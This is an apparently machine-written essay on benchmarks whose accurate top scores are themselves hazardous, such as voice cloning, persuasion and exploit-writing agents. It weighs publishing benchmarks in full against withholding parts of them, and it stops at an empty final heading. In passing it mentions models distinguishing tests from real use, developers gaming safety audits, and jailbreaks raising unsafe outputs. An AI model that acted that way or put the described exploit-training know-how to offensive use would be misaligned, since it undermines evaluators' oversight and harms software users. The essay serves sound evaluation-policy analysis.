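# When hitting a capability benchmark target is itself the hazard

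## What it means for a benchmark target to be the hazard

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The scoring rule produces a number called the metric. Researchers usually also have a target, which is a value of the metric that would count as success. For a synthetic voice, the target might be the rating that listeners give a recording of the real speaker.

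In some fields, an accurate top score on a benchmark can itself be the source of risk. Researchers in these fields rate progress by how real an image looks, how closely a cloned voice matches its owner, how far a chatbot moves people's opinions or how many software flaws an agent can turn into working attacks. Most criticism of benchmarks concerns a different problem, misleading scores, which arise when test questions leak into a model's training data (contamination) or a system learns a shortcut that earns points without the skill. Even people who agree that an accurate score can be a risk disagree about how to handle the benchmark.

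### What benchmarks are for

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern practice to the late 1980s, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a major funder of AI research in the United States, needed a way to tell whether its money was producing progress. Under its scheme, researchers worked on concrete problems with public data, and evaluators scored the resulting systems on data the builders had not seen. A benchmark of this type has four parts: a problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public ranking, or leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to tell which digit a small image of handwriting shows. The score of a model f on n test items is an average:

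R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ is the correct answer, and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer. The function ℓ converts the difference between the two answers into an error. On MNIST the best methods now get about 99.87% of the digits right, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

Researchers choose the target, which is not part of the formula. For example, in *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) announced that their voice cloner had reached "human parity", meaning that its speech scored higher than the genuine recordings.

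Measuring is one of four things that benchmarks do in practice, and directing research effort is another. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes competition on leaderboards as the main way machine learning has advanced, and counts more than 15,000 papers that used CIFAR-10, a single set of tiny images. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a colleague's term, the "iron rule", for the custom behind this, in which a new method is accepted largely because it beats the best earlier score.

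A benchmark can also become a training signal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, because training improves a numerical cost function. The cost function and the published metric usually differ, but researchers can train on the metric itself. In *RealGen* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues rewarded an image generator for getting past detectors built to spot synthetic images.

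Finally, developers advertise their success on benchmarks. The Max Planck essay notes that technology executives recite their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. Anyone looking for a tool to misuse can read the same scores as customers and investors.

### The test for a hazardous target

A benchmark target is hazardous if reaching it without gaming the benchmark creates risk. This can be tested by considering whether a perfect score would increase the risk. A perfect score for a voice cloner would, because it means that listeners can no longer tell an impostor from a relative. MNIST isn't hazardous in this way, since a perfect digit reader could do almost nothing that a 99.87% accurate one cannot.

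*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". According to the guide, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide compares each actor's position to a partly built ladder, whose rungs are money, expertise, materials and access. The question is which missing rungs AI supplies. A voice clone supplies one to a fraudster who already has the victim's telephone number and a plausible story, but it is much less useful to a propagandist who has no audience.

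By design, the test covers only the risk that reaching a target adds, not the benefits. A hazardous target may well be worth reaching for its benefits. For example, Chen and colleagues hope that voice cloning could produce speech for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke.

Some researchers would object that such a test catches far too much. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that most capabilities are dangerous in some application, that most people have many of the supposedly dangerous ones, and that norms and incentives keep them from doing harm. It concludes that evaluators should look for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. Gupta and Reddie (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *The LLM Mirage*, a critique of American AI security policy. They would count a system that can design new pathogens or exploit unknown software flaws as weaponized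 by its performance alone, partly because the developer's intent is hard to prove.

A capability does not by itself determine how much harm follows, so the objection is correct on that point, but its comparison with people is weaker. A gifted human mimic makes one call at a time and can go to prison for it, whereas a copied model gives the same ability to strangers whom the norms may not restrain. The comparison is therefore less reassuring when a capability is easier to copy.

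### Three links between score and harm

Targets can pass the test for different reasons. The simplest is that the score may measure how well a deception works. A metric for photorealism or voice match measures how readily people, or automatic detectors, mistake something synthetic for something real, which is the same mistake a fraudster needs them to make. Once a laboratory reaches the target, misuse requires no further technical step. Chen and colleagues name impersonation and the spoofing of voice identification as risks in the same introduction where they announce human parity.

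In other cases the score measures a dual-use ability, meaning one that can protect or harm depending on who uses it. Writing exploits is an example. An exploit is an input or program that turns a software flaw into a real breach, such as running code without permission. Defenders write exploits to learn which flaws most urgently need repair, and attackers write them to break in. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), whose *ExploitGym* scores AI agents on writing exploits, call exploitation inherently dual-use. An agent with a perfect score would strengthen both sides, so the net effect would depend on who had it first and how quickly software owners could install repairs.

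Raising the score may also damage something the score does not measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the particular training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A metric that counts only changes of opinion would show the gain in persuasiveness but not the loss of accuracy.

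One benchmark can show more than one of these links. A persuasion benchmark measures the same outcome that a manipulator's campaign aims for. The skill it measures could also help a health service encourage vaccination or a hostile government discourage it, and raising the score may reduce accuracy. Someone who treats the benchmark only as a dual-use problem will look for ways to control access, and may never notice that approved users are spreading falsehoods too.

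### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it was meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets and saw the relation between those statistics and inflation break down.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. It distinguishes four mechanisms. First, selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happened to raise it. Second, extreme scores may lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Third, an intervention can raise the metric without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Fourth, other people can manipulate the measure to serve their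 own aims.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put this into an equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the metric, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. The paper represents optimization by considering only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, then letting m grow. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero, and G has four times the variance of ξ, the paper's result implies that the expected value of G is about four-fifths of m for large m. The paper calls this case benign because the goal keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between the two fades among the top scorers. In the "weak" case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In the "strong" case, it falls towards its minimum as the metric climbs, which can happen when extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values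 of the goal.

A hazardous target does harm even when ξ is zero. The metric then equals the goal, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply, but the harm remains because it comes from G. If G is the real ability to clone a voice, the sad case in Majka and El-Mhamdi's scheme, a strong Goodhart effect, is reassuring because the cloner gets worse while its published score rises sharply. The public is then safer than the score would indicate.

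The usual repairs for Goodhart's law therefore do not help here and may do harm. Fresh test items, hidden answers and better-chosen raters all shrink ξ, which gives defenders a more accurate warning but also gives developers a more reliable guide to the capability.

The boundary between a hazardous target and a Goodhart failure is less sharp when the score does not count the thing that is harmed. For example, a system that persuades people by lying has met the target of a persuasion benchmark without gaming it, if the benchmark is meant to find systems that change minds. If the benchmark is meant to find systems that leave people better informed, the same result is a Goodhart failure, because persuasiveness is a poor proxy for that. Benchmark builders should therefore state what they want to find.

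### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory plays listeners equal numbers of genuine and cloned recordings and asks them to label each one as genuine or cloned. Listeners are right 80% of the time with the old cloner and 50% of the time with the new one, the same as guessing. The example assumes that they mistake clones for real voices as often as they mistake real voices for clones. A fraudster then uses each cloner to make 1,000 calls to people who judge voices as the test listeners do.

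When accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the number of calls that pass as genuine rises from 200 to 500 out of 1,000. The laboratory's paper would report success because the share of clones accepted as human rose from 20% to 50%, and that share also measures the fraudster's success.

If the 1,000 fraudulent calls are mixed with 9,000 genuine ones, 10% of all the calls are fraudulent. With the old cloner, people accept 200 fraudulent calls and 7,200 genuine ones, so only 2.7% of the calls they accept are fraudulent. With the new cloner, they accept 500 fraudulent calls and 4,500 genuine ones, so the share is 10%, the same as if they had accepted calls at random, and listening no longer helps them tell which calls are genuine.

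The symmetric figures assume that listeners misjudge real and cloned voices equally often. A trusting listener who accepts every real voice and 40% of the clones also scores 80% on a balanced test, but lets 400 of 1,000 fraudulent calls pass. A listener who believes every voice scores 50% and lets all 1,000 pass. People answering the telephone probably lean towards trust, so the symmetric figures are more likely too low than too high. Even when a call passes, no theft occurs until the victim sends money.

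### When a high score is a warning

The benchmarks described so far show a field's progress, and their users want high scores. Developers or outside examiners run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model can do something harmful, so a high score is bad news. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes their purpose as finding out whether a system is approaching or passing a capability threshold, a level of ability that makes severe harm possible. Examiners cannot stage the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks and leave a safety margin below the threshold.

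*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes testing whether a model has a dangerous ability from testing its propensity, meaning how readily it would use that ability. A model may be able to write an exploit yet refuse every request for one. The distinction matters most where someone can remove the refusals, as with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

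Developers have acted on such results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The two kinds of test can use identical tasks. Wang and colleagues note that a higher score on their exploit benchmark reflects stronger abilities or risks, and does not necessarily mean the model is better or safer. A company selling security tools could advertise that score, while a safety team could cite it as a reason to delay a release.

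An inflated score is the more harmful error on a progress benchmark because it wins undeserved credit, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation a deflated score is worse because it lets a dangerous model through. Evaluators therefore work hard to elicit a model's best performance, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The incentive to cheat also reverses, since a developer now gains from a low score. Shevlane and colleagues compare a developer that trains a model to pass an external safety audit with Volkswagen's conduct over emissions tests.

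### What a release contains

A full benchmark release has six layers that a research team could release separately, though debates about whether to "publish a benchmark" often treat them as one. When the target is hazardous, each layer gives an attacker something different.

| Layer | Contents | Possible value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores and rankings | Proof that the act is feasible, and the name of the best system for it |
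| Method | How the testers built the tasks and drew out strong performance | Prompts and techniques that would work on a similar model |
| Tasks | The test items | Material for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model |
| Test harness | The environment that runs a system and the code that grades it | An automatic reward for any number of practice attempts |
| Solutions | Reference answers | A finished specimen of the harmful act |
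| Run logs | Step-by-step records of each attempt | Worked demonstrations, including near misses that an expert could complete |

A benchmark is easy to publish openly when its tasks are harmless. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, comes with its tasks, harness, grading tests, reference solutions and scores, so outsiders can re-run and audit every item. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which covers ordinary desktop work such as notes and calendars, also includes logs of the screenshots, actions and outcomes for all 676 tasks.

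In biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks relevant to biosecurity, leaves out the prompt for its Screening Evasion task. Its impact statement acknowledges an "attention hazard", the danger that publication alone will point people towards a harmful possibility, but judges that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweigh it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives advice on each element of a report. For example, it advises naming the models tested, but without drawing undue attention to any that readily produce harmful information and lack safeguards.

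Publishing only the scores still carries some of the hazard. Shevlane and colleagues list results among the items that are dangerous to share, along with evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and models trained to be dangerous. They draw a comparison with the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was, by one account, that one could be built. Policymakers nevertheless need the scores more than any other part of the benchmark. The harness deserves more concern than it usually gets, because anyone who has it can train against the metric without seeing a solution.

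### Four positions

Researchers and policymakers can respond to a hazardous target in four main ways, and can combine them, for instance by publishing the scores but withholding the solutions.

One response is to publish the benchmark in full. The argument is that defenders cannot prepare for an ability that only a few laboratories have measured. This position depends mainly on whether testing at full strength reduces risk more than it adds to it, a question that is starkest in cyber security.

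Others would withhold part of the release, such as the solutions or the run logs. This approach depends on withholding to delay misuse. If a competent stranger can rebuild the missing piece in a month, the secrecy inconveniences honest researchers for very little benefit. The history of voice cloning offers a way to check how much delay withholding provides.

A third group would cap the target, so that scores above a fixed level earn no further credit. A cap on realism can slow a technology only if the published metric was speeding it up. Commercial demand might have driven image generators to photorealism without a leaderboard, in which case the cap would change what researchers report but not what they build.

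The remaining proposal is to replace the target. A speech benchmark could measure how intelligible a synthetic voice is instead of how closely it resembles a particular person's voice, and a persuasion benchmark could measure how well informed people are after talking to a chatbot instead of how far their opinions moved. This works only if the useful part of the old target can be separated from the harmful part. That is hardest to judge in persuasion, because the facts that inform a listener may be the same ones that persuade them.

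## The case for publishing the benchmark in full

Supporters of full publication want a benchmark's results, tasks and harness to be open to everyone. They accept that a high score can be a danger, but they think secrecy makes the danger worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Society cannot prepare for an ability that it cannot see.
2. A published score helps attackers less than it helps defenders and regulators.
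3. Outsiders cannot check a test that they cannot run.
4. The ability will arrive whether or not anyone publishes the test.

These premises support releasing different parts of the benchmark. Preparation requires little more than the scores, but outside checking requires the tasks and the harness. Supporters also argue that publishing any of these does little harm because the ability will arrive anyway.

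### Christiano's argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the fullest argument for openness in a 2023 essay, which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals' *managing risks of our own work*, which explains the team's publishing decisions, refers readers to the essay and endorses its conclusion, though less confidently than Christiano does.

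Christiano was writing about language model agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as running commands or browsing the web. He wanted researchers to share their tasks, test frameworks, results and frank accounts of what agents do well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results. His main worry was that AI systems might take control from people, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to misuse by fraudsters and hackers.

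Christiano expected the benefits to come from better understanding. A developer who underestimates a model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Governments respond to abilities they know about. Even a careful developer can wrongly assume, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

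He conceded that sharing also speeds up AI development. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and researchers may learn from better tests what to improve. He called these effects real, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger.

Part of his reasoning about the cost comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose sharing speeds up agents by one day now. Christiano guessed that about half a day would come back later, because the early work uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made in the future. He also thought that a day gained later, when AI is powerful and more people are working on its risks, is worth at least twice as much as a day now. If r is the share of the day that comes back and v is the relative value of a later day, the net effect, measured in present days, is:

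rv − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero, so the acceleration causes no net loss. Christiano regarded any value of r from 0 to 0.9 as reasonable. With v = 2, those values give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

The value of r depends on how much people already invest in the field. Christiano noted that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings the future forward by one day. It is positive only where investment is low, and he had in mind a world where billions went to larger models and only millions to agents. Agents have since become a central product. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes spending $2.6 million on one model's reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, mostly on coding and tool use. By Christiano's reasoning, r for agents is now probably close to zero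 or negative. The case for sharing then depends only on the value of understanding, which he considered large enough to justify it.

Few supporters ask for publication without exceptions. One published checklist for AI laboratories recommends always releasing results, and releasing questions, tasks and methods unless they are dangerous. It gives tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example of the exception, and recommends publishing a small subset of them and offering more to other laboratories, governments and auditors.

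How much that exception covers depends on what counts as dangerous. A biology question may itself contain harmful information. A cyber task built on a patched flaw contains little that an attacker could use directly, so it would be judged safe on its contents, even if practising on thousands of such tasks made an agent a better hacker.

### How cyber benchmark builders justify release

*Cybench* (2024) draws its tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which security specialists break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden string of text. Its ethics statement compares hacking agents to penetration-testing tools such as Metasploit, which companies use to attack their own systems but criminals can also use. The paper argues that one more release would add little risk because other groups had already released similar work. It also argues that regulators need evidence and that science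 needs reproducible results.

The team acknowledged that release might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents, which could do more harm than existing tools. It was somewhat reassured by how weak agents were at the time. The best model solved 17.5% of the tasks unaided in a single attempt, and no model working unaided solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The statement also lists faster scientific progress as a benefit of release, so the same acceleration appears as both a risk and a benefit.

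*BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on real flaws that companies had paid people to report, repeats this reasoning and adds that its tasks include repairing flaws, which favours defenders. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 13 Android apps and wrote that they had weighed the matter as the two earlier teams did and followed their choice. The three papers share a first author, Andy Zhang, and several senior authors, so their agreement is better evidence of one group's consistency than of a consensus among security researchers.

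*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) released the data and harness for a test covering 920 flaws in 139 open-source projects. The paper acknowledged that the work could make attacks easier, and relied mainly on two safeguards. Every flaw was already public and fixed before it was added to the test, and agents must write fixes as well as find flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran agents only against their own copies of the apps, reported new flaws to the apps' maintainers, and held back the agents' working exploits.

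Using repaired flaws protects people who have installed the repairs from those flaws. It doesn't limit the skill an agent gains from practice, because an agent can learn as much from an old flaw as from a new one.

Agents are also no longer as weak as those that reassured the *Cybench* team in 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws fixed in a single release of Firefox. In their own test, the best agent broke a security rule in seven of the 13 apps by writing a malicious app, even though it had only a scrambled version of each target's code. A team that follows the 2024 precedent today needs a new argument about the risk from capable agents.

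### Who learns from a published score

Some evidence suggests that public tests help people prepare. *BountyBench* reports that *Cybench* gave government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic an empirical basis for their safety work.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report what a model can do both before and after they add safeguards. Without the pre-safeguard results, nobody can plan for a user who gets around the safeguards or a thief who steals the model. They surveyed seven systems and found that most companies reported only one of the two, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

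Their own case study shows what outsiders can do with an open test. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that is mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the original questions, so capability scores alone would have made them look equally risky, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

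Christiano thinks scores favour the public because people who work with models already know what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Many criminals already know too. A fraudster can try several voice cloners in an afternoon, but a legislator probably never will.

This reasoning is weaker when a test is expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 attempts of up to two hours each. An attacker who reads their paper learns which agent performed best. He also learns that two of the five agents refused in 25% and 42% of their runs, while the others showed no refusals in the available records. Regulators and developers need that information too, but publishing it saves the attacker the cost of running the tests.

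A public harness can also help defenders directly. The harness from Zhang and colleagues includes 495 "probes", programs that check whether an attack has broken a specific security rule, such as the rule that no other app may change a phone's recorded location. Software maintainers now receive more reports of flaws than they can review. They could run each reported attack against such probes and deal first with the ones shown to break a rule.

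### Checking a test and training on it

The best reason to publish more than scores is to allow outside checks. When Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a test of cyber skills, it had made little effort to draw out the models' best performance. Google's Project Naptime reran the test with basic improvements and raised the score on one class of tasks from 5% to 100%. Anyone who had trusted the original figure would have badly underestimated the models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a project on training hacking agents, has an appendix on problems in three public tests, including *Cybench*.

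*CyberGym* (2025) shows both the value and the risk of access to a benchmark. It contains 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. In each task, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

Xiaomi found several faults in this design. If the repair was incomplete, the checker could reject a correct input. Unrelated changes between the two versions could also alter the verdict, and some descriptions were vague or wrong.

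Xiaomi looked for faults because it wanted a reliable training reward. It built its own checker, which compares the type and location of the crash with the original report of the flaw, and then trained its agents on tasks of the same kind. Its previous model scored 40.0 on *CyberGym*, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports 94.0 for the new one. On ExploitBench, which measures how far an agent can turn a flaw into an attack, the score rose from 16.6 to 47.9.

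The whole gain cannot be attributed to the cyber training, because the new model differs from the old one in many ways and cyber tasks made up only 4% of its reinforcement learning. Xiaomi also scored *CyberGym* with its own corrections, so the 94.0 is not directly comparable with other laboratories' results. Still, the case supports the main objection to full publication, that developers can practise on the test.

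Supporters can reply that the practice material was already public. Xiaomi's training tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source software for crashes and has tens of thousands of confirmed examples. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a method that automatically turned 658 public hacking challenges into training environments. *Cyber-Zero* needs no working environment, because one language model plays the hacker while another imitates the computer. Hiding a single benchmark would not have stopped any of this work.

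The reply shows that Xiaomi could have trained its agents without the benchmark, but *CyberGym* still gave Xiaomi a checker to improve on and a public score to beat. The reply also depends on the large archive of graded examples that already existed for software flaws. In a field without such an archive, a benchmark may be the first large supply of graded practice.

A related worry is that models may have seen published answers in training. Shi and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Under the same spending limit, Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones, which suggests that it gained little from memory. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 21.7% and 13.0%, a gap that could still be due to chance. This comparison can detect accidental exposure to answers, but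 it would miss a laboratory's deliberate training on similar tasks, because the resulting skill would carry over to new flaws.

A developer may be able to have trusted auditors check a benchmark without publishing it in full. However, the people who found the faults in *CyberGym* and *Cybench* were training their own hacking agents, and a list of approved auditors might well have left them out.

### Publicity and competition

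Another objection is that a public score gives developers something to compete for. Xiaomi's report lists cyber scores in the same table as coding and office work, next to figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On ExploitBench, Xiaomi's best model scored 47.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5, which looks like a gap to close to a customer or a manager.

One reader of Christiano's essay foresaw this problem in 2023 and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. The reply was that ARC Evals had published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes models hard to compare. Withholding each model's results works for a private test, but once the harness is public, anyone can run it and publish a ranking. It would also deny Bowen and colleagues the per-model figures they want.

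Supporters of full publication therefore have to argue that competition does little extra harm. Christiano thought that developers were already working so hard that more enthusiasm would add little, while governments would respond strongly to clearer information. That is plausible for general ability, but less so for a narrow skill. A company that devotes 4% of its training tasks to cyber security could devote many more if its customers start to care about the score.

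### "It will come anyway"

ARC Evals described a case that tests the claim that publication makes no difference. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals on its own, told the team he had been inspired by the description of the team's tests in the report OpenAI published with GPT-4. The team answered that someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway, and pointed out that LangChain, another tool for building agents, had appeared earlier and independently. Christiano similarly noted that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had separately discovered that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

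Independent discoveries are good evidence that a particular idea was about to be found. The general claim that everything is found eventually is too broad. It would justify publishing a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw, since someone would find the flaw sooner or later, yet Zhang and colleagues withhold such exploits. It also weakens the case for openness, because if information always becomes public, defenders will eventually have it without deliberate publication.

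Whether publication helps depends on how much it speeds up each side. If it brings the attackers' ability forward by a days and the defence against it forward by b days, people are exposed for b − a fewer days.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ability would arrive on day 300 and the defence on day 400, leaving people exposed for 100 days. If publication moves these dates to day 280 and day 350, the exposure falls to 70 days. If the defence moves only to day 390, the exposure rises to 110 days. The inevitability argument is that publication brings the ability forward only slightly. This doesn't tell us how much earlier the defence would arrive, and even a slightly earlier ability does harm if publication brings the defence forward by less.

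Another weakness of the claim that each release adds little risk is that small risks add up. *Cybench* cited earlier releases as a reason its own would make little difference. *BountyBench* then made the same argument, with *Cybench* among the earlier releases. If ten teams each bring an ability forward by five days, the total is 50 days, even though each team can truthfully say it contributed only five. A team that held back would prevent only its own five days and would lose the benefits of its release. This suggests that a conference or funder, which sees many releases, is better placed to judge the total than any one team.

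*Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, from METR (formerly ARC Evals), sets a stricter standard. In it, METR accepts that releasing full details of its methods could make harmful abilities easier to develop. Under its standard, METR should impose risks only when they are small compared with those AI developers impose and bring proportionate benefits. The first condition becomes easier to meet as developers take more risks, so the second is more demanding.

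### What full publication has to show

Supporters have to show that b is larger than a for the tasks and the harness, not only for the scores. They would need dated examples of repairs, safeguards or delayed releases that happened because outsiders could run a public test, and would have to weigh these against cases such as Xiaomi's, in which a developer built on such a test.

Some of the benefits supporters cite do not depend on publication. Zhang and colleagues found 23 unreported flaws while building and running their benchmark, and maintainers have repaired seven of them so far. Those repairs would have happened even if the team had never released the benchmark. Safety institutes' use of *Cybench* is better evidence for publishing, although a private copy might have served them just as well. Supporters therefore also need to show that members of the public find important faults that approved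 auditors would miss.

The argument is harder to make outside cyber security. A team that tests hacking agents can wait until maintainers have fixed a flaw before publishing it. The builders of a voice-cloning benchmark can't wait for a fix, because human hearing can't be patched like software. They would have to show that publication leads banks and telephone companies to stop relying on voices before fraudsters use better clones.

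## The case for withholding part of the benchmark

People who favour withholding start with fields such as voice cloning, where no fix is expected. They want benchmark builders to grade each part of a release by its risk. Everyone might see the scores, for example, while only approved researchers get the test items. Builders then have to judge who would benefit from each part.

### True information that does harm

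*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, it fits a hazardous target, where the danger comes from an accurate score.

Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a capable developer may need only the general approach, or proof that the thing can be done. An attention hazard, the kind acknowledged in *ABC-Bench*, can arise even when the dangerous option is already public, because pointing to it saves an adversary from searching through the many possible ways of doing harm.

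A benchmark's reference solutions are the clearest data hazard, and the first high score may be an idea hazard. A leaderboard that ranks voice cloners is an attention hazard even if anyone can already download every cloner on it.

Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and that clumsy suppression tends to backfire. For example, *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also left open how the harms of information compare with its benefits, so a benchmark builder could accept all his categories and still publish everything.

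### When publication favours attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) takes up the comparison that Bostrom left open. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it.

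In their framework, attackers gain from a publication only if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can use it. Defenders must meet the same two conditions to gain. In addition, someone has to work on a solution, an effective one has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk at a bearable cost.

The attackers' side can be written as a simple product:

gain = u × (1 − d)

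An attacker's gain from a publication can be modelled as u(1 − d), where u is the chance that the attacker can use the knowledge and d is the chance that the attacker would have obtained it without the publication. With invented numbers, an intelligence agency with u = 0.95 and d = 0.9 gains about 0.1, because it probably had the knowledge already. An amateur with u = 0.05 and d = 0 gains 0.05, because amateurs can rarely use the knowledge. A competent fraud ring with u = 0.6 and d = 0.1 gains 0.54. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

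The zone differs for each part of a release, which is the main argument for withholding only some parts. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a scientific insight to help capable groups that nearly found it themselves, and code to help less capable ones. If withholding the test harness lowers the fraud ring's u from 0.6 to 0.2, the ring's gain falls to 0.18. The agency loses almost nothing because it can write its own harness, but it had little to gain anyway.

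Some argue that software security is a poor model for other fields because software is unusually easy to repair. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but telephone companies would have to monitor calls, and the software would sometimes flag real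 people.

Publishing a detector can also help people evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which generates fake news articles. They found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion is not by itself a recommendation to withhold. Since 2020, software has also become a weaker example of publication helping defenders. Zhang and colleagues note that submissions to platforms that pay for reported flaws have more than doubled since early 2026, and that some programmes have paused payments. If maintainers cannot keep up, publishing a flaw helps defenders less than it used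 to.

Shevlane and Dafoe also answer the claim that someone else will publish anyway. They argue that researchers should choose the policy they want the whole field to follow, regardless of how little one more paper adds.

### The MLCommons release rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has written release rules for a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models. A good result means that a model resisted, so the target is not hazardous. But the test items are attacks, and releasing all of them would make a collection of working jailbreaks available.

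Under the rules, the decision to release something depends on four properties of the weakness it reveals, as well as on possible consequences further on:

- Severity is how much harm the weakness could lead to.
- Transferability is whether the same attack works on other systems.
- Scalability is whether an attacker can repeat it many times at little cost.
- Patchability is whether anyone can repair it. Nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

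By these tests, a software flaw that every user has repaired is safe to describe. A method of cloning voices from a short sample does badly on all four, since it works on almost anyone's voice, costs little to repeat, can be used to empty a bank account and exploits a weakness in listeners that nobody can patch. The rules set no weights or cut-offs, so two careful teams could reach different decisions about the same material.

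MLCommons treated every publication as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For weapons of mass destruction, where specialized knowledge is the main obstacle, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. It examined results on child sexual exploitation just as closely, but child-safety experts advised that figures for each model would help the organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons can't yet attach margins of error to those figures because its automatic judge makes too many mistakes, but it now expects to publish them in later versions once it can.

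### What teams withhold, layer by layer

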